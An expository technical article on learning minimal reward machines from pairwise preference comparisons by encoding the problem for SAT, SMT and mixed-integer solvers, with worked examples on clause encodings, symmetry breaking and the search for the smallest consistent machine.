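# Synthesising minimal reward machines from pairwise trace comparisons with constraint solvers

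## Reward machines, trace comparisons and constraint solvers

Synthesising a reward machine from comparisons means working out what someone wants an agent to do from judgements about which of two sequences of events is better. A reward machine is a finite automaton, with a small, fixed number of internal states, that reads events one at a time and outputs a numerical reward for each. A constraint solver, a general-purpose program for finding values that meet a set of conditions, searches for the machine with the fewest states that is consistent with all the judgements.

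The term "reward" comes from reinforcement learning, where an agent tries actions and learns the behaviour that collects the most reward. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) starts from the observation that this reward signal does not occur in nature and somebody has to program it. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) describes reward machines as the memory that a multi-stage task requires, and calls writing one by hand "a daunting task". Synthesising the machine from trace comparisons avoids writing it by hand.

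### Rewards that depend on history

The standard illustration, from Toro Icarte and colleagues, is a robot in an office that must deliver coffee without breaking any decorations. It picks up coffee on one square, delivers it on another, and breaks any decoration it steps on. Suppose a detector turns the robot's movements into three event labels: coffee, office and decoration. A *trace* is a finite sequence of such labels, and the *alphabet* is the set of labels that can occur. One run might give the trace "coffee, office" and another "office, coffee".

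The first run should receive a reward of 1 and the second a reward of 0, although both contain the same two events. A rule based only on the current event can't assign these rewards, because "office" must give a reward of 1 in one run and 0 in the other. Such rewards are *non-Markovian*, meaning they depend on what happened earlier as well as on the current step. Assigning them requires memory, though this task needs very little.

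| State | on "coffee" | on "office" | on "decoration" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coffee yet (start) | pay 0, go to "carrying" | pay 0, stay | pay 0, go to "over" |
| Carrying coffee | pay 0, stay | pay 1, go to "over" | pay 0, go to "over" |
| Over | pay 0, stay | pay 0, stay | pay 0, stay |

Formally, a *reward machine* has a finite set of states U, a start state u₀, an alphabet Σ, a transition function δ: U × Σ → U that gives the next state, and a reward function ρ: U × Σ → ℝ that gives the reward. It is a *Mealy machine*, the older term in automata theory for an automaton whose output depends on the current state and the label just read. Toro Icarte and colleagues call this a "simple" reward machine, and also allow a more general kind that outputs a reward function at each step instead of a number. The simple kind is the usual target for learning. *Online Learning of Non-Markovian Reward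 Models* (2020) adds a null observation, which gives a fixed default reward, for the many steps on which nothing of interest happens.

A reward machine with one state can express any Markovian reward. With more states, it can separate histories that a finite set of regular expressions (patterns built from sequence, choice and repetition) can separate. A finite machine cannot count without limit, so it cannot express a reward that depends on how many times the agent has reached a given place, an example given by Toro Icarte and colleagues.

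The *return* of a trace is the sum of the rewards that the machine pays along it, possibly discounted so that later rewards weigh less. If the machine pays r₁, r₂, …, rₙ, the return is

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ,

with a discount factor γ above 0 and no greater than 1. With γ = 1 this is the plain sum, which *Synthesis from LTL with Reward Optimization in Sampled Oblivious Environments* (2024) uses with whole-number rewards. The choice matters even in the office. At γ = 1 the traces "coffee, office" and "office, coffee, office" both return 1. At γ = 0.9 the direct trip returns 0.9 and the detour 0.81, so the same machine now ranks one above the other.

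A closely related type, the *Moore machine*, attaches its output to the state it reaches, whichever transition led there. Hsiung, Biswas and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries*, note that each type can be converted into the other. The conversion can change the number of states. The office machine has three states, but a Moore machine that gives the same rewards needs four, because "just delivered" must output 1 and "over" must output 0, and one state cannot do both. So "smallest" is well defined only once the type of machine is fixed.

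### What a comparison tells a learner

A *comparison* is the answer a teacher (a person or a program) gives about two traces. The teacher either prefers one, written ab ≻ ba when ab is better, or judges them tied. Most algorithms for learning automata use richer data, either the output on a particular trace, which for a reward machine means numbers, or the answer to a *membership query*, which is whether a particular trace fulfils the task.

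The two successful office runs, the direct trip and the detour, both deliver the coffee, so pass/fail labels cannot separate them. A comparison can record that the teacher prefers the direct trip. A numerical score could too, but the teacher would have to produce a number, and Hsiung, Biswas and Chaudhuri cite earlier work showing that people are better at comparing than at giving specific values. *Learning Formal Specifications from Membership and Preference Queries* (Shah, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, 2023) cites other studies for the claim that people make fewer mistakes when comparing than when assigning pass/fail labels, and tend to like the task better. The teacher does not have to be human. Hsiung, Biswas and Chaudhuri imagine collecting traffic-camera footage of drivers who swerve around debris and ranking each manoeuvre by how often drivers chose it.

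A pairwise comparison leaves out a good deal of information. In the set-up of *Learning Quantitative Automata Modulo Theories* (Hsiung, Chaudhuri and Biswas, 2024), each answer is 1, 0 or −1, for better, equal or worse. The answer doesn't show how much better one trace is than the other, or how good either is in absolute terms, so the better trace may still be a failure. It also doesn't identify the event that made the difference, which someone building a machine step by step would want to know.

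Multiplying every reward in a machine by the same positive number multiplies every return by that number, so no comparison of returns changes. Comparisons alone therefore cannot determine the scale of the rewards, however many the teacher supplies. Shah and colleagues also allow the answer "incomparable", which gives their learner no information. Citing earlier work, they say that comparisons are more accurate than pass/fail labels but less informative.

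### What the solvers take in and give back

A *SAT solver* takes a Boolean formula, a statement built from true-or-false variables with "and", "or" and "not", and decides whether some assignment of values makes it true. Barnoff and Bright (2026), in *Improving SAT Solvers on Orthogonal Latin Square Problems*, describe the general method, which is to write the search problem as a formula that is satisfiable if and only if the problem has a solution, then decode a satisfying assignment into a solution. Their sample formula, (p ∨ q) ∧ p ∧ (¬p ∨ q), in which ∨ means "or", ∧ "and" and ¬ "not", is true when p and q are both true. Adding the condition ¬q makes it unsatisfiable, because p must be true and q must then be true as well. If the encoding is right, an "unsatisfiable" result proves that the original problem has no solution, which is much stronger than merely failing to find one. A search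 for a small machine relies on this proof to rule out two states before trying three.

A solver timeout does not prove that a problem has no solution. Barnoff and Bright recount an earlier search that used the solver Kissat to look for pairs of 10 × 10 Latin squares (grids in which each symbol occurs once in every row and column). On the hardest case, 24 of 49 runs had found no solution after a week, although other runs on the same case found solutions.

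An *SMT solver* (for "satisfiability modulo theories") accepts formulas that can also include numbers and other structured objects. Barrett, Tinelli and colleagues (2025), in *Satisfiability Modulo Theories*, illustrate this with a school puzzle: in 10 years Alice will be twice as old as Bob is now, and in 22 years Bob will be twice as old as Alice is now. Given the equations a + 10 = 2b and b + 22 = 2a, the solver returns "sat" and a *model*, here a = 18 and b = 14. For rewards, the useful theory is linear arithmetic, which allows sums of variables with constant coefficients to be compared using =, < or ≤, and these comparisons to be combined freely with "and", "or" and "not". SMT solvers do this arithmetic exactly, but Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that they are typically slower than floating-point tools when most of the difficulty is in the arithmetic.

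In an exercise, Barrett and colleagues ask the reader to change 22 years to 20 in the same puzzle. The puzzle then has no solution in whole numbers, but it has one in real numbers, with Alice at 16⅔ and Bob at 13⅓. An "unsat" result therefore rules out only solutions to the problem as encoded. If a solver finds that no two-state machine with whole-number rewards fits the answers, one with fractional rewards still might.

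*MaxSMT* handles conditions that cannot all hold. In *νZ*, which describes the optimising extension of Microsoft's SMT solver Z3, Bjørner and Phan define the input as one hard formula F₀ and soft formulas F₁, …, Fₙ, each with a weight wᵢ. The solver must satisfy F₀ while maximising the total weight of the soft formulas that hold. A lecture on Z3 gives an example with soft formulas a (weight 1), b (weight 2) and c (weight 3), and hard rules that a equals c and that a and b are not both true. Making a and c true satisfies weight 4, against 2 for making b true, so the solver leaves b false. Comparisons can also conflict. Suppose a teacher prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. No machine of any size can give the preferred trace a higher return in all three comparisons, so with hard constraints the search through larger and larger machines would fail at every size. If the comparisons are soft, the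 solver can drop one and continue.

A *mixed-integer programme* expresses a problem's constraints as linear inequalities. In the standard form, which Gleixner's *Computational Mixed-Integer Programming* presents as a generalisation of SAT, the task is to minimise a linear cost cᵀx subject to Ax ≤ b, where some entries of x must be whole numbers and the rest may be fractions. A Boolean variable becomes a variable that is either 0 or 1, and the clause p ∨ q becomes p + q ≥ 1. The solver returns a lowest-cost solution or reports that the programme is infeasible, the counterpart of "unsatisfiable". It can also stop early with a solution and a guarantee of how far its cost is from the lowest possible. According to *Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2025), Hyde and Santos formulated reward-machine learning this way in 2024, using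 constraints to encode both the machine's structure and its agreement with the data.

Many mixed-integer solvers use floating-point arithmetic, so they may report infeasibility because of rounding errors. This is a problem when infeasibility is meant to prove that no smaller machine exists. Cheung, Gleixner and Steffy (2016) proposed a certificate format that lists statements for a separate program to check in order, using a few inference rules. Since version 10, the open-source solver SCIP has had an optional exact mode for linear problems that can produce certificates for independent checking.

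### The synthesis problem

A solver needs each comparison as a condition on the machine, and "ab is better than ba" is not one yet. Someone has to decide what the preference implies about states and outputs. The literature has three readings:

- On the *summed-reward reading*, which Hsiung, Chaudhuri and Biswas use, the preferred trace has the higher return.
- On the *final-outcome reading*, which Hsiung, Biswas and Chaudhuri use, the preferred trace ends in a state with a higher-ranked output.
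- On the *acceptance reading*, which Shah and colleagues use, a trace that fails the task is never preferred to one that fulfils it.

Once a reading is fixed, a machine is *consistent* if it violates none of the comparisons, and a consistent machine is *minimal* if no other consistent machine has fewer states. Given an alphabet and a finite list of comparisons, the problem is to find a minimal machine, of which there may be several.

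The learner is asked for a machine with the fewest states because it could otherwise fit the comparisons without generalising. It could store every trace in a *prefix tree*, which has one node for each distinct beginning, so that traces share the beginnings they have in common, and then choose an output at each node to satisfy the comparisons. Such a tree would agree with any consistent set of comparisons but would give no useful prediction for a new trace. Shah and colleagues appeal to Occam's razor and measure complexity by the number of states. All three groups also let the learner ask an *equivalence query*, in which it proposes a machine and the teacher either confirms it or returns a trace on which the machine is wrong. Shah and colleagues admit that such queries are often impractical, and that in practice testing on sampled traces replaces them.

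A very small instance already contains most of the difficulty. The alphabet is {a, b} and the teacher has given two answers:

ab ≻ ba  and  abab ≻ ab.

The first comparison is between ab and ba, which contain the same two labels in opposite orders. The second is between abab and its first half, ab. If a stands for picking up coffee and b for reaching the office, the teacher prefers fetching before delivering, and prefers two deliveries to one. Under the summed-reward reading, the office machine in the table satisfies the first preference because it gives a reward of 1 for ab and 0 for ba. It violates the second because it gives no reward after the first delivery, so abab and ab have the same return.

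## Encoding a machine of fixed size and searching for the smallest

A formula has a fixed number of variables, so a solver cannot search machines of every size at once. Learners therefore choose a number of states n, write a formula that describes every machine with n states, and add constraints from the data. The part of the formula that describes the machine is the same whether a comparison concerns total reward, final outcome or task acceptance. Most of that part comes from older work on learning automata from pass/fail labels.

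### The prefix tree and its variables

The encoding starts from the prefix tree of the traces. In the running example, with ab ≻ ba and abab ≻ ab, the traces are ab, ba and abab. Their distinct prefixes are ε (the empty prefix), a, ab, aba, abab, b and ba, so the tree has seven nodes, joined by six edges that each add one label. The trace ab has no separate branch because it is a prefix of abab.

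A machine that reads these traces is in some state after every prefix. If it has fewer than seven states, some prefixes must share one, and learning comes down to deciding which. Two families of Boolean variables express the decision:

- x(v,i) is true if prefix v ends in state i.
- y(σ,i,j) is true if label σ leads from state i to state j.

The x variables assign the tree's nodes to states, and the y variables are the machine's transition table. With two states, the running example has 14 x variables and 8 y variables.

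### The shared clauses

*Symmetry Breaking Predicates for SAT-based DFA Identification* (Ulyantsev, Zakirzyanov and Shalyto, 2016) gives a full list of clauses for pass/fail data. The table below contains those that don't mention the pass/fail labels, plus a clause that fixes the start state as number 1. The last column gives the clause counts for the running example with n = 2.

| Clause | Meaning | Count |
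|---|---|---|
| x(ε,1) | the machine begins in state 1 | 1 |
| x(v,1) ∨ … ∨ x(v,n) | each prefix ends in at least one state | 7 |
| ¬x(v,i) ∨ ¬x(v,j), for i < j | each prefix ends in at most one state | 7 |
| y(σ,i,1) ∨ … ∨ y(σ,i,n) | each label leads somewhere from each state | 4 |
| ¬y(σ,i,j) ∨ ¬y(σ,i,k), for j < k | no label leads to two places from one state | 4 |
| ¬x(v,i) ∨ ¬y(σ,i,j) ∨ x(vσ,j) | tree edges agree with transitions | 24 |

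The agreement clause means that if prefix v ends in state i, and σ leads from i to j, then prefix vσ ends in j. There is one such clause for every tree edge and every pair of states (i, j), which gives 6 × 4 = 24 clauses. Together they ensure that if two prefixes end in the same state, they also end in the same state after being extended with the same symbols. For example, if a and aba end in the same state, then ab and abab must too.

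Encodings differ slightly in which clauses they include. Ulyantsev and colleagues add the converse of the agreement clause: if v ends in i and vσ ends in j, then σ leads from i to j. The other clauses already imply this, so it removes no solutions, but such redundant clauses can let a solver reach a contradiction sooner. In *Advice-Guided Reinforcement Learning in a non-Markovian Environment*, Neider, Gaglione and colleagues leave out the two rows that give each prefix exactly one state. The start and agreement clauses already force the correct x variables to be true, and any others that are true can only make the formula harder to satisfy.

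Here is one two-state solution for the running example. State 2 means "the last label was a", and state 1 covers everything else.

| State | on a | on b |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (start) | go to 2 | stay in 1 |
| 2 | stay in 2 | go to 1 |

Once the solver has chosen these transitions, the clauses determine the x variables one at a time. The start clause makes x(ε,1) true. Since a leads from 1 to 2, the agreement clause makes x(a,2) true, and since b leads from 2 to 1, it makes x(ab,1) true. Continuing through the tree in this way puts aba in state 2, abab in 1, b in 1 and ba in 2.

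Any other transition table also extends to exactly one satisfying assignment. Two states and two labels give four transitions with two possible targets each, so there are 2⁴ = 16 tables. The 22 variables have about 4.2 million combinations of values, and the 47 shared clauses cut these to 16. They can't cut further because they don't encode which traces are good. The shared clauses are satisfiable even with one state, where every prefix ends in state 1, so only the data can rule out a small machine.

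### From pass/fail labels to observed rewards

The original problem is to find the smallest automaton that accepts one list of traces and rejects another. Ulyantsev and colleagues cite a 1978 proof by Gold that it is NP-complete to decide whether an automaton within a given size limit exists. Checking a proposed automaton is quick, but no known method finds one quickly in every case, and most computer scientists expect that none exists. Ulyantsev and colleagues also cite a 1993 result by Pitt and Warmuth that, if none exists, no efficient method can guarantee even to come within a polynomial factor of the smallest size.

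The same difficulty arises with at least one kind of comparison data. Suppose a teacher prefers every passing trace to every failing one. On the final-outcome reading, every passing trace must end in a state with a higher output than the final state of any failing trace. A threshold between the two groups of outputs turns the machine into a pass/fail automaton with the same states. An automaton can also be turned back into a machine by having its accepting states output 1 and the rest 0. So a fast method for finding the smallest machine from comparisons would also solve Gold's problem.

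Heule and Verwer's 2010 encoding treats the problem as graph colouring. Each node of the prefix tree is coloured with a state of the automaton, and two nodes need different colours if merging them would merge an accepted trace with a rejected one. In a third family of variables, z(i) is true if state i accepts. For an accepted trace v the encoding adds ¬x(v,i) ∨ z(i) for each state i, and for a rejected trace ¬x(v,i) ∨ ¬z(i). A version of this method won StaMInA, a competition in learning state machines. Heule and Verwer also ran several steps of a greedy merging algorithm before calling the solver, which shrinks the search, but the result is no longer guaranteed to be the smallest automaton. Ulyantsev and colleagues leave out the greedy merging.

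*Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gavran and colleagues, 2019) brought reward machines into this line of work. The agent acts on its current guess at the reward machine and compares the rewards it receives with those the guess predicts. If they differ, it stores the trace with its rewards and infers a new smallest machine from all the stored traces. Xu and colleagues note that this inference is also NP-complete, by Gold's result. They describe a SAT-based solution but judge that it does not scale to large problems. Their experiments instead use a polynomial-time merging algorithm, for which their convergence proof does not hold.

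Neider and colleagues wrote out the SAT version in full. They add variables o(i,σ,r), true if state i pays reward r on label σ, and require exactly one r for each state and label. The candidates for r are the finitely many rewards that appear in the data. The clause that brings in the observations, in the notation used here, is

¬x(v,i) ∨ o(i,σ,r),

for every state i and every tree edge from v to vσ on which the agent received reward r. If v ends in state i, then state i must pay r on σ.

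Suppose the environment had given rewards 0, 1, 0, 1 along abab and 0, 0 along ba. With one state, the first b of abab requires o(1,b,1) and the b of ba requires o(1,b,0). A state gives only one reward per label, so the formula is unsatisfiable. With two states, the prefixes a and aba must both end in state 2, because b gives reward 1 after each of them and 0 at the start. Six of the 16 transition tables meet these conditions, including the one in the table above.

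*Using Large Language Models to Automate and Expedite Reinforcement Learning* (Meshkat Alsadat, Gaglione and colleagues, 2024) reuses these formulas and proves them correct by induction on the length of the prefix. The machine starts in the right state. If the x variables give the right state after v, the agreement clause gives the right state after vσ, and the reward clause makes the machine output the reward the agent observed on σ. Every solution is therefore a consistent machine. Conversely, setting the variables according to the runs of any consistent machine with n states gives a solution, so if the formulas are unsatisfiable, a learner can conclude that no consistent machine of that size exists.

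The encoding can also include knowledge that does not come from traces. Neider and colleagues let a user supply an "advice" automaton that marks which traces might earn a positive reward. Further variables record which states of the machine and the advice automaton can occur together, and a clause forbids a positive reward wherever the advice excludes one. In an office task with four stages, advice that specified the whole sequence cut the median inference time from 149 seconds to half a second. If an observed reward contradicts the advice, the algorithm drops the advice and infers the machine again.

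### Searching for the smallest size

Neider and colleagues start with n = 1 and raise n by one until the formula becomes satisfiable. With the rewards above, the solver returns "unsatisfiable" at n = 1 and "satisfiable" at n = 2. The solution at n = 2 gives the machine, and since no one-state machine satisfies the formula, two states are the minimum for these traces.

An unsatisfiable result at n − 1 states also rules out all smaller sizes, because feasibility is *monotone* in n, meaning that if some machine with n states fits the data, so does one with n + 1. The larger machine is the original plus a state that no transition enters, so it never reaches that state and behaves the same.

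Monotonicity would also permit a binary search, which Xu and colleagues mention as an alternative. It would double n until a machine exists and then repeatedly halve the remaining interval. Searching upward one state at a time still has advantages. The formula grows with n, so the early attempts are quick to solve, whereas a binary search may test machines much larger than the answer. Both methods must also prove minimality by showing that no machine with one state fewer exists, which tends to be the hardest refutation because that size only just fails. For small machines, binary search may not even reduce the number of solver calls. If the smallest machine has four states, the upward search tests sizes 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the binary search tests 1, 2, 4 and 3.

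More data cannot lower the minimum size, since new traces only add clauses. A learner that receives traces in batches can therefore begin each search at the size where the last one ended. The proof of minimality holds only for the traces already seen, because the next trace may require a third state. The proof also doesn't establish that the smallest machine is the one the teacher has in mind.

A time limit can undermine the proof that a machine is the smallest. The search loop that Ulyantsev and colleagues present sets a time limit on each solver call and moves to the next size unless the result is "satisfiable". If the solver runs out of time at four states and then finds a machine with five, the loop returns the five-state machine, although one with four may exist.

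The search through larger and larger machines may also never end. Verginis, Koprulu and colleagues (2022), in *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies*, study an agent whose sensors sometimes report the wrong labels. Two runs can then produce the same label sequence but different rewards, which no deterministic machine of any size can reproduce. They limit the number of states and fall back on the last valid machine, but point out that the limit must be known in advance and that a generous one can require a great deal of computing time.

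The prefix tree gives a bound that needs no such knowledge. If any machine fits the data, so does the tree with the right outputs (transitions that no trace uses can go anywhere). So if the formula is unsatisfiable when n equals the number of nodes, it is unsatisfiable for every n. For the running example, the search could stop at seven states. With long traces the bound is too large to reach in practice, and it is quicker to check the data for contradictions first. When rewards are observed, a contradiction is a prefix that appears with two different rewards on its last label.

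### Machines that differ only in their numbering

The state numbers are arbitrary, except that the start state is always 1. Renumbering the other states gives a different solution of the formula but the same machine. If every state is reachable, each machine with n states appears (n − 1)! times among the solutions, which is once for two states, 6 times for four and 362,880 times for ten. Ulyantsev and colleagues give n!, which would be the count if the start state could also be renumbered.

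The copies matter most when the formula is unsatisfiable, because the solver may have to rule out the same candidate machine under every numbering to prove that no solution exists, whereas it needs only one copy to find a solution. *Symmetry breaking* adds clauses that admit only some of the numberings, ideally one for each machine.

Ulyantsev and colleagues number the states in breadth-first order. They start from state 1, follow the labels in alphabetical order and number each new state as it appears, then do the same from state 2, and so on. For example, if a three-state machine moves from its start to one new state on a and to another on b, breadth-first order numbers them 2 and 3 respectively. The clauses have to exclude the numbering that swaps them.

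They do this with a variable p(j,i), true if i is the *parent* of j, meaning the lowest-numbered state with a transition to j. Three conditions fix the order:

- Every state except the first has a parent with a lower number.
- State j + 1 never has a lower-numbered parent than state j.
- If j and j + 1 have the same parent, the alphabetically first label that leads from the parent to j comes before the first that leads to j + 1.

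With only two labels, the third condition reduces to ¬p(j,i) ∨ ¬p(j+1,i) ∨ y(a,i,j). In the swapped numbering, state 1 is the parent of both 2 and 3, so p(2,1) and p(3,1) are true. Label a leads from state 1 to state 3, so y(a,1,2) is false and the clause fails.

The first condition also requires every state to be reachable, so the argument for monotonicity can no longer rely on an unreachable spare state. A machine with n states has at least n transitions, and n − 1 of them are enough to reach every state. Redirecting a remaining transition to a duplicate of its old target gives a machine with n + 1 reachable states and the same behaviour. Increasing the size one state at a time therefore still proves that the first machine found is minimal.

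Heule and Verwer instead broke the symmetry using conflicts between prefixes, meaning pairs of prefixes that can't share a state. In the example with observed rewards, the prefixes ε and *a* are in conflict because *b* gives a reward of 0 after one and 1 after the other. With pass/fail labels, a conflict can lie further down the tree. In an example from Ulyantsev and colleagues, *bbb* passes and *abbb* fails. The prefixes ε and *a* are also in conflict here, because reading *bbb* from a shared state would have to lead to both acceptance and rejection.

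In a set of k prefixes that all conflict with one another (a *clique* in the graph of conflicts), every prefix needs its own state. The encoder can assign these states the numbers 1 to k, which leaves at most (n − k)! ways to number the rest. The machine needs at least k states, so the search can start at n = k. In the example, ε and a form a clique of two, so the search can skip n = 1. Finding the largest clique is hard, so Heule and Verwer use a greedy search for a large one.

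An encoder can't use both methods together, because the numbers given to the clique may contradict the breadth-first order. On random pass/fail problems with target automata of 10 to 20 states, Ulyantsev and colleagues found breadth-first ordering faster at every size. It also works when some labels may be wrong, because it constrains only the transitions. Fixing prefixes to different states is then unsafe, since an apparent conflict between them may come from a wrong label. On noisy data for which no five-state automaton existed, breadth-first ordering cut the average time to prove this from 257 seconds to 12. For pairwise comparisons, its main advantage is this independence from the labels, since the same clauses work under all three readings and when some answers may be wrong.

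Allowing only one numbering per machine also makes it practical to list every smallest machine. After each solution, Ulyantsev and colleagues add a clause that forbids that exact set of transitions and run the solver again. Without symmetry breaking, the solver would return the same machine under its other numberings. Transitions that no trace uses cause another kind of duplication. In the two-state machine above, no trace reads a from state 2, so that transition could go to either state and the machine would still fit the data. A further clause turns every unused transition into a loop, which reduces the six tables that fit the observed rewards to five.

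Those five machines are different, and the data don't determine which is correct. How often this happens depends on the amount of data. With ten-state targets, 99 of 100 random problems had more than one smallest automaton when there were 50 labelled strings, compared with 12 of 100 when there were 250.

### Without observed rewards

An observed reward attaches a known amount to a known edge of the tree. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025), in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, instead assume access to the behaviour of an agent that already acts optimally for the unknown machine. If the agent behaves differently in the same place after two label sequences v and w, then v and w must end in different machine states. In the notation used here, the constraint is ¬x(v,i) ∨ ¬x(w,i) for every state i. One such pair rules out a machine with a single state. Where repeating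 a label is known to change nothing, they add the condition that if σ leads from i to j, it also leads from j to j.

On the final-outcome reading, a comparison such as ab ≻ ba forces the two traces to end in different states, with the higher output at the end of ab. On the summed-reward reading, it constrains the machine much less. A one-state machine without discounting gives ab and ba the same total, so at least one of the labels a and b must lead away from the start state. The clause ¬y(a,1,1) ∨ ¬y(b,1,1) encodes this without determining which. No pair of prefixes is certain to conflict, so there is no clique of conflicting prefixes to assign to distinct states in advance.

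The reward clause ¬x(v,i) ∨ o(i,σ,r) cannot be used because it needs a value for r, which a comparison does not provide. Comparisons also do not provide the list of candidate rewards, which Neider and colleagues took from their data. On the summed-reward reading, the rewards become unknown numbers, and a single comparison constrains every transition that either trace uses.

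## Reading a comparison as a difference in total reward

On the summed-reward reading, w ≻ w′ means that trace w has a higher return than trace w′. The best argument for this reading is that reinforcement learners maximise return. On this view, a teacher who compares two runs is telling the agent which one it should have produced. A reward machine that gives the preferred run the higher return turns that judgement directly into a training signal.

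Sums can also express amounts and trade-offs. Suppose a teacher prefers two deliveries with one broken decoration to one delivery with none broken. If each delivery adds d to the total reward and each breakage subtracts p, the preference means that 2d − p > d, so p < d.

Researchers who learn rewards from human comparisons usually read them this way too. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) describes the standard model, in which the probability that a person prefers w to w′ is 1/(1 + e^(−Δ)), where Δ is the return of w minus the return of w′. Under this model, people sometimes prefer the trace with the lower return, mostly when the two returns are close. Hard constraints in a solver correspond to the limiting case, in which the teacher always picks the trace with the higher return.

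The same paper argues for a rival model based on *regret*, which is how far a run falls short of the best the agent could have done. The regret and summed-reward models agree when both runs start in the same place, end the task and involve no chance. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) points out that if two runs share a start, subtracting one regret from the other cancels the value of the starting position.

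### Known transitions

Suppose first that the machine's transitions are known and only its rewards are missing. Leave out discounting for now, so that γ = 1. Let c(w) be the vector that counts how often trace w uses each transition, and let r be the vector of rewards on those transitions. The return of w is then c(w)·r, and the comparison w ≻ w′ becomes

(c(w) − c(w′))·r > 0.

The counts are fixed numbers, so the comparison is a linear inequality in the rewards. The two-state machine from the previous section can illustrate this. State 2 means "the last label was a", and state 1 covers everything else.

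| Trace | a from 1 | b from 1 | a from 2 | b from 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ab | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| ba | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| abab | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Subtracting rows turns ab ≻ ba into r(2,b) − r(1,b) > 0 and abab ≻ ab into r(1,a) + r(2,b) > 0. Setting r(2,b) to 1 and the other three rewards to 0 satisfies both. The machine then gives a reward of 1 whenever a b immediately follows an a, so the returns are 1 for ab, 0 for ba and 2 for abab.

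Inequalities of this form also appear in robotics. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019) assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, so each ranked pair of runs confines the weights to one side of a plane through the origin. In a reward machine, the transition counts serve as the features, but they are not known in advance because they depend on the machine's transitions.

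### The margin

*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) writes the constraint from a comparison with ≥ 0 instead of > 0. A solver could satisfy every such constraint by setting all rewards to zero, which produces a useless machine. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) excludes the zero solution by fixing the length of the weight vector at 1, since only its direction matters. That condition isn't linear, however. A linear alternative is to demand a margin:

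(c(w) − c(w′))·r ≥ 1.

When rewards are unbounded, requiring each difference in return to be at least 1, rather than just positive, doesn't make any satisfiable set of comparisons unsatisfiable. Suppose some rewards satisfy all the strict inequalities, and let m be the smallest difference in return among the comparisons. The list of comparisons is finite, so m is positive. Dividing every reward by m makes the smallest difference exactly 1.

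Bounds on the rewards prevent this rescaling. Suppose every reward must lie between 0 and 1, the labels are a, b and c, and the teacher has answered aa ≻ ab and bc ≻ cc. A one-state machine with rewards 1, 0.5 and 0 for a, b and c agrees with both answers. But with a margin of 1, a one-state machine would need r(a) ≥ r(b) + 1 and r(b) ≥ r(c) + 1, which puts a and c at least 2 apart. The solver correctly reports that this is impossible, and the search tries two states. If a leads from state 1 to state 2 while b and c stay in state 1, both constraints can be met, because the first comparison depends on rewards in state 2 and the second on rewards in state 1. The search therefore returns a two-state machine as the smallest, although a one-state machine fits the answers.

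An SMT solver avoids the problem because it accepts strict inequalities. With a solver that only accepts ≥, the margin can be a variable that the solver maximises, and any positive optimum shows that the comparisons can hold. If all rewards are whole numbers, undiscounted returns are too, so "> 0" is equivalent to "≥ 1". Requiring whole-number rewards can make the smallest machine larger only when the rewards are bounded, because otherwise multiplying a fractional solution by a common denominator gives a whole-number solution of the same size.

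### When no rewards work

For a given set of transitions, Gordan's theorem, a result from 1873 about systems of linear inequalities, characterises exactly when the comparisons are impossible to satisfy. Put the difference vectors c(w) − c(w′) into a matrix D with one row per comparison. Exactly one of these statements is true:

- Some reward vector r makes every entry of Dr positive.
- Some vector y, with no negative entries and at least one positive entry, makes yᵀD = 0.

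The entries of y can be whole numbers because the entries of D are. Each entry of y gives the number of times to repeat a comparison so that the preferred traces, taken together, use every transition exactly as often as the other traces. The two groups then have the same total return under any rewards, but the preferred traces should have more.

For example, suppose the teacher likes repetition and so prefers both aa and bb to ab. Together, aa and bb contain two a's and two b's, as do two copies of ab, so no one-state machine can satisfy both comparisons. The two-state machine above can, by giving a reward of 1 for an a in state 2 and 1 for a b in state 1. The returns are then 1 for aa, 2 for bb and 0 for ab.

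In the running example, a one-state machine gives ab and ba the same total, so the difference vector is zero and the first constraint becomes 0 ≥ 1. With two states, the second comparison can't be part of any balanced combination, because abab is longer than ab while ab and ba have equal length. A transition table therefore fails only if ab and ba use the same transitions, which happens only if both labels loop on the start state. Four of the 16 two-state tables do this, so 12 fit the comparisons. Only six fit in the previous section, where the learner observed the rewards directly.

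No machine of any size can satisfy a cycle of preferences, like the one in the discussion of MaxSMT. If rewards are unbounded, every set of preferences without a cycle has a machine that satisfies it. The traces can be put in order and given numerical values that respect that order, and a machine shaped like the prefix tree can produce those values as returns. Each edge's reward is the value at its lower end minus the value at its upper end, so the rewards along a trace add up to that trace's value. (The empty trace must have value 0, which a constant shift of all the values ensures.) If a learner checks for cycles first and finds none, the upward search is therefore guaranteed to succeed.

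### Unknown transitions

When the transitions are unknown, the counts c(w) are unknown too, so c(w)·r multiplies unknowns by unknowns and is no longer linear. Shehab and colleagues can find the transitions first, with a SAT solver, and the rewards in a separate step. But with comparisons of returns, a transition table is acceptable only if suitable rewards exist for it, so the solver has to find both together.

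A running total removes the products. Give every prefix v in the tree a *return variable* ρ(v), set ρ(ε) = 0, and for every tree edge from v to vσ and every state i add

if x(v,i), then ρ(vσ) = ρ(v) + r(i,σ).

Each comparison w ≻ w′ then adds the constraint ρ(w) − ρ(w′) ≥ 1. The shared clauses put each prefix in exactly one state, so exactly one of the n equations for each edge applies. By induction along the trace, ρ(v) equals the return of v. For the running example with two states, the six edges give 12 conditional equations, in addition to the 47 shared clauses.

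A search of arXiv found no paper that publishes this encoding for a fixed list of comparisons, so the construction here combines standard parts. Besides the shared clauses, the main part is building up values recursively, which has a close precedent in *SMT-Based Active Learning of Weighted Automata* (Ferreira, Batz and Silva, 2026). A weighted automaton assigns a value to each trace by combining weights along its transitions, and the learner in that paper receives the exact value of every trace it queries. Its encoding has one variable for each state and suffix, representing the value of reading that suffix from that state. A deterministic reward machine needs only one variable per prefix, because it follows a single path from a known start.

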